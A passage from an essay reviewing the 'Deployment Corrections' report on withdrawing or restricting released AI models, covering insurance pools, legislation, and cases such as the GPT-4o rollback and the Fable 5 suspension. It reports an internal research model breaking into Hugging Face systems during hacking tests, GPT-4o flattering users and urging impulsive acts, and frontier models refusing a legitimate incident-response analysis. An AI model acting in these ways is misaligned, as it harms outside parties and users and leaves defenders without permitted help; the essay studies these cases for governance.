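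Customers may also have very little time to adjust. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes a notice from Vercel, a platform that gives software developers access to AI models. Vercel suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know "if or when" access would return. Like Tay and Galactica, Fable 5 had been public for only days, so suspending it probably caused much less disruption than suspending an established model would.

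Some customers do have an alternative. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, half of the respondents used both open and closed models, and 21% used only closed ones. Those who use both could not necessarily replace one with the other at short notice. And if they switch to an open-weight model that has the same fault, its developer can't withdraw it.

### Losing customers to a less cautious company

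The last recommendation is for developers and regulators to work together by sharing threat models and lessons from incidents, setting up hotlines and other secure channels for emergencies, and creating incentives to withdraw a model when necessary. Computer-security teams already warn each other about flaws before making them public. But a software company mostly warns its own customers, whereas an AI developer might have to tell competitors about a weakness in its best product. O'Brien and colleagues think such warnings could require outside incentives, such as regulation.

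The deeper problem is that a cautious company bears the cost of a correction while its competitors gain customers. If those competitors sell a model with the same dangerous ability, the public may not be much safer. Anthropic made a related complaint about the Fable 5 order, saying that the technique behind it had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, switching off one model left the ability available elsewhere.

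Customers can also switch suppliers fairly easily. Mozilla reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Google had received the most weekly requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, overtook it in August 2026. That month, eight of the ten most-used models by volume of text had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, because the service exists to make switching easy. Still, an agreement among American companies alone would leave customers with many other suppliers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that reducing this pressure may require international governance.

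"Deployment Corrections" mentions three incentives, mostly in a footnote: financial rewards for companies that invest in preparation, liability for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly, and an insurance pool that covers part of the cost of withdrawing one.

The last two could work together by lowering the risk at which a company would withdraw a model. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost a company $100 million, and the company would owe $1 billion if it left the model running and a disaster followed. A company that cared only about money would withdraw the model once it thought the chance of disaster was above 10%. If the pool repaid 60% of the cost of withdrawal, the company would lose $40 million and the threshold would fall to 4%. Doubling the liability instead would lower the threshold to 5%.

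Liability has a limit, though, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, and "Deployment Corrections" is about disasters that could kill millions. The pool is therefore the more interesting idea for catastrophic risk, because it makes caution cheaper.

O'Brien and colleagues base the pool on protection and indemnity clubs, through which shipowners insure one another against large losses. They note that it would need rules on membership and payment to prevent free riding. Otherwise, a company that tested its models badly might rely on its competitors to pay for its withdrawals. They describe the pool as covering a company that is required to withdraw a model. Unless it also covered voluntary withdrawals, a company would have a reason to wait for an order, even though the pool is meant to encourage early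 action.

Some laws now require or permit withdrawal, but the insurance pool and the financial rewards for preparation still appear untested for AI. The pool may also be harder to run than the maritime one it is based on. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a flaw in one model may exist in the others, so the companies could all need to claim at once. There are many shipowners, and their accidents are mostly unrelated.

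## How was the report received, and has practice followed it?

Researchers have adopted the term and the list of restrictions from "Deployment Corrections", and at least one company cites the report in a safety policy. Nobody seems to have tried its idea of an insurance pool.

Some of the repetition comes from IAPS itself. Its 2024 paper *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* restates the argument, lists the same five categories of restriction and reprints the diagram of the four stages. This isn't evidence that the argument had persuaded anyone outside the institute.

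The December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press presents the stages and restrictions with approval and compares them with the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It concludes that none of the three companies had a clear, detailed plan for an incident after release. Anthropic, for instance, had promised to develop procedures for severe jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), but its policy gave no further details.

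The most substantial response is in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical problems. The paper has more than 30 authors, one of them at IAPS. It has a section named after deployment corrections and makes two points about them.

One criticism is that O'Brien and colleagues treated the subject as corporate procedure and left most of the technical work undone. Reuel and colleagues, for example, want ways to shut a model down without breaking the services that depend on it. The criticism is fair, because "Deployment Corrections" tells a developer to agree on fallbacks with its customers, but not how to move a hospital's requests to an older model that accepts shorter prompts and formats its answers differently.

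They also argue that shutting down a model, or altering it to correct a problem, conflicts with scientists' need for stable models. If a developer retrains a model to remove a dangerous ability, researchers who repeat an earlier experiment may get a different result and be unable to tell why. Market removal needn't cause this problem, since the developer could still let approved researchers use the model. Decommissioning would end the research permanently. That loss is small compared with a catastrophe, but it matters more if companies act early and on slight evidence, as O'Brien and colleagues also want them to.

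Nobody appears to have published a sustained rebuttal of the report. When the Tech Policy Press article was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, its only comment was an automatic summary. This lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the proposals are right, because few people would object to a company having a plan, and they are more likely to object when someone uses it.

### A survey of experts

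In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate 27 safety measures for large general-purpose models. They approached 303 people with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 replied. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce risk in four areas: critical sectors, democracy, weapons and public health, and harmful bias. They could also call a measure infeasible, and they chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

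Uuk and colleagues cite "Deployment Corrections" as a source for six of the measures and as the only source for two of them, limits on fine-tuning and limits on risky capabilities such as autonomy and web browsing. Depending on the risk area, 51% to 84% of experts agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective. For reporting incidents and sharing security information, the range was 70% to 91%, the best result in the survey. It was 51% to 78% for red lines set by an outside body, which would halt development and deployment as soon as a model crossed them.

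These figures don't test the report. Respondents did not see where the measures came from, and it was only one of seven sources for incident reporting. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. Those assumptions remove most of what could stop a deployment correction from working. People in industry, who would have to operate the measures, made up 17% of those approached but only 8% of those who replied.

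The survey also didn't ask about simply rolling back or withdrawing a released model, the most drastic corrections. The closest of its 27 measures was the outside body's red line. Respondents also rated filtering as a standing safeguard, not as a correction added or tightened after something has gone wrong. The results suggest that experts like several of the report's tools, but not that they expect a company to use them well in an emergency.

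### Laws and company policies

Lawmakers have adopted rules that resemble parts of the report. Senators were discussing AI recalls before it was published, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the report influenced the rules.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the report's proposals on withdrawal. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. This addresses companies that are reluctant to act, a problem O'Brien and colleagues mostly left to incentives. But a dialogue is better suited to a dispute about slowly accumulating evidence than to a fault that doubles in an hour, so a developer would still need its own plan.

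The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act is closer to the report's cycle of monitoring and response. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they should evaluate a model throughout its life and keep checking whether their safeguards work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

California's SB 53 relies on companies' own promises. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A $1 million fine would hardly influence a company that stood to lose $100 million by withdrawing a model. The law may also encourage vague promises, since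 a company that promises only to consider a pause can't easily break its promise.

Many of the promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Most also scored near zero on finding risks that nobody had yet identified.

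Those weaknesses would matter a great deal in an emergency, when staff need to know what counts as a trigger and who may act on it. But the scores measure only what companies had written down, so a developer with a good on-call team and a vague document would score badly.

One company framework, NVIDIA's, does cite the report. METR lists it among 12 such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which cites the report for the option of removing a model from the market, or deleting it, as a last resort. The paper also mentions rolling a model back and reducing access after misuse, but doesn't cite the report for either.

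NVIDIA's scoring system gives a rough idea of how much a rollback reduces risk. It multiplies a hazard's likelihood, severity and observability, each with a maximum of 4, so the worst hazard scores 64. Severity is the sum of two scores, each from 0.5 to 2, for how long the hazard lasts and how fast it begins. If a rollback made the worst hazard transient instead of permanent, its severity would fall from 4 to 2.5 and its total score from 64 to 40. Most of the score would remain, which seems right for a harm that arrives faster than anyone can react.

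The citation shows that the report influenced NVIDIA, but NVIDIA is an unusual case. The company said it was not developing frontier models at the time. It also publishes models for download, and it acknowledges in its framework that this leaves fewer ways to reduce the risk.

Other work resembles the report but doesn't show that the report had any effect. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats restricting or revoking access to a model as part of the response to an AI emergency. It recommends blameless reviews afterwards, so that the people closest to the incident speak honestly. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that the field still had much of the practical work to do, including exercises that simulate a stolen model or a compromised training process, tools for returning to a version known to be safe, and separate playbooks for developers,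 deployers and regulators. Nearly three years after the report, the ideas were familiar, but tested tools and procedures for carrying them out still seemed to be missing.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Companies have nevertheless corrected models in use. In February 2024 Google restricted one feature of Gemini, pausing its ability to generate images of people after a problem with the output. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

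OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

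Preparation was the weakest of the four stages. OpenAI had an earlier version to restore, but it had set no trigger for sycophancy because none of its release tests tracked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Monitoring caught the problem within about two days, although user feedback, one of the obvious signals, was unreliable because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem. A rule that automatically closes the service when complaints reach a set limit, like the one the developer of Model D used, might never have taken effect.

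In the execution stage, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick, mild measure while it prepared a full rollback. O'Brien and colleagues advise much the same approach. The prompt change isn't strictly a deployment correction, because it restricts nobody's access, but it contained some of the harm. The rollback was slow because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had been helping people design pathogens, a rollback that took a day would have been far too slow, and OpenAI would have had to switch the model off before restoring the old one.

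OpenAI then did much of what "Deployment Corrections" recommends for the recovery stage. It published a review of its mistakes, said it was adding tests for sycophancy, and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good. It also admitted it should have told users about the update. Neither account mentions an outside reviewer or cites the report, so the similarity to the report's four stages doesn't show that OpenAI was following it.

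This was an easy case because the previous version was available, hardly anyone could have come to depend on an update a few days old, and an embarrassing chatbot was bad for business as well as for users. The episode shows that a developer can roll back a very large service within days, but it is poor evidence of what a company would do if the correction meant losing its best product.

### How Fable 5 came back

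The suspension of Fable 5 hurt Anthropic more, although the government forced it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how it ended. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

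Government researchers tested the new safeguards. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after government approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The repair, outside test and staged return all match what O'Brien and colleagues recommend, and Opus 4.8 is a fallback that takes over one request at a time. But we can learn little from this case about their high bar for restoring a dangerous model, because Anthropic never accepted that Fable 5 was dangerous. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit.

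The two sides disagreed about what should trigger a withdrawal. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop, since no developer can yet prevent them all. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake in the order, but its argument is a good one against very sensitive triggers.

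Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic promised to start introducing countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, to have a team watch for reports around the clock, and to notify the government promptly about serious cases.

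All this is close to the triggers, duty team and emergency channels in "Deployment Corrections", though Anthropic does not cite the report. However, the scale covers only cases where people trick a model into helping them, so it could not be used to rate a model that caused harm on its own initiative, as Model D did.

Customers may have learned to avoid depending on models that a developer can withdraw. *Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, advises businesses to list every process that depends on a single model and to test fallback models before they need them. O'Brien and colleagues would agree, but *Total Recall* also suggests exploring models that businesses can run on their own machines, to avoid outside control. If many customers switch to such models, each withdrawal will affect fewer of them than the last.

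### Harm from a model that nobody had released

The fictional Model D caused damage while the public was using it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its production systems. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI linked the intrusion to its internal tests of hacking ability, which it had run with reduced safeguards. In August OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a research model that it used only internally. Models from Anthropic and other developers also reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

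Most of the report's restrictions would have had no effect on IM1, because it had no customers to block, no public API to close and no earlier version for users to return to. Even when a company already sells the model it is testing, limiting customers' access does not stop the copy being tested. O'Brien and colleagues proposed corrections as a second layer of defence behind testing, but in this case the testing caused the harm.

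Parts of the report's procedure could still apply to tests. A developer could treat an unexpected internet connection as a trigger, have a duty team monitor its tests, and let that team shut one down without an executive's approval. SB 53 may push companies to do this because, as Stelling and colleagues note, the frameworks it requires must also cover internal deployments, though it isn't clear that a test counts as an internal deployment.

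The response at Hugging Face also showed that filters can hinder defenders. The company's team wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran itself, so no provider could restrict its use and the evidence stayed within the company. Developers could reduce such refusals by putting known incident responders on an allowlist in advance.

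Decisions made before release are also different from corrections. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon, before release. Such decisions can prevent the need for a correction, and they may cost a company a lot of expected revenue. But customers haven't built anything on the model yet, so the developer doesn't need fallbacks and won't break anyone's product.

A company can use a list of approved users to limit a release or to recover from a withdrawal. Anthropic originally gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners, which was a release decision. When it readmitted some American organisations after the suspension, it used a similar list to recover from a withdrawal. Counting every cautious release as a deployment correction would make companies look more ready to withdraw a popular product than they have so far shown themselves to be.
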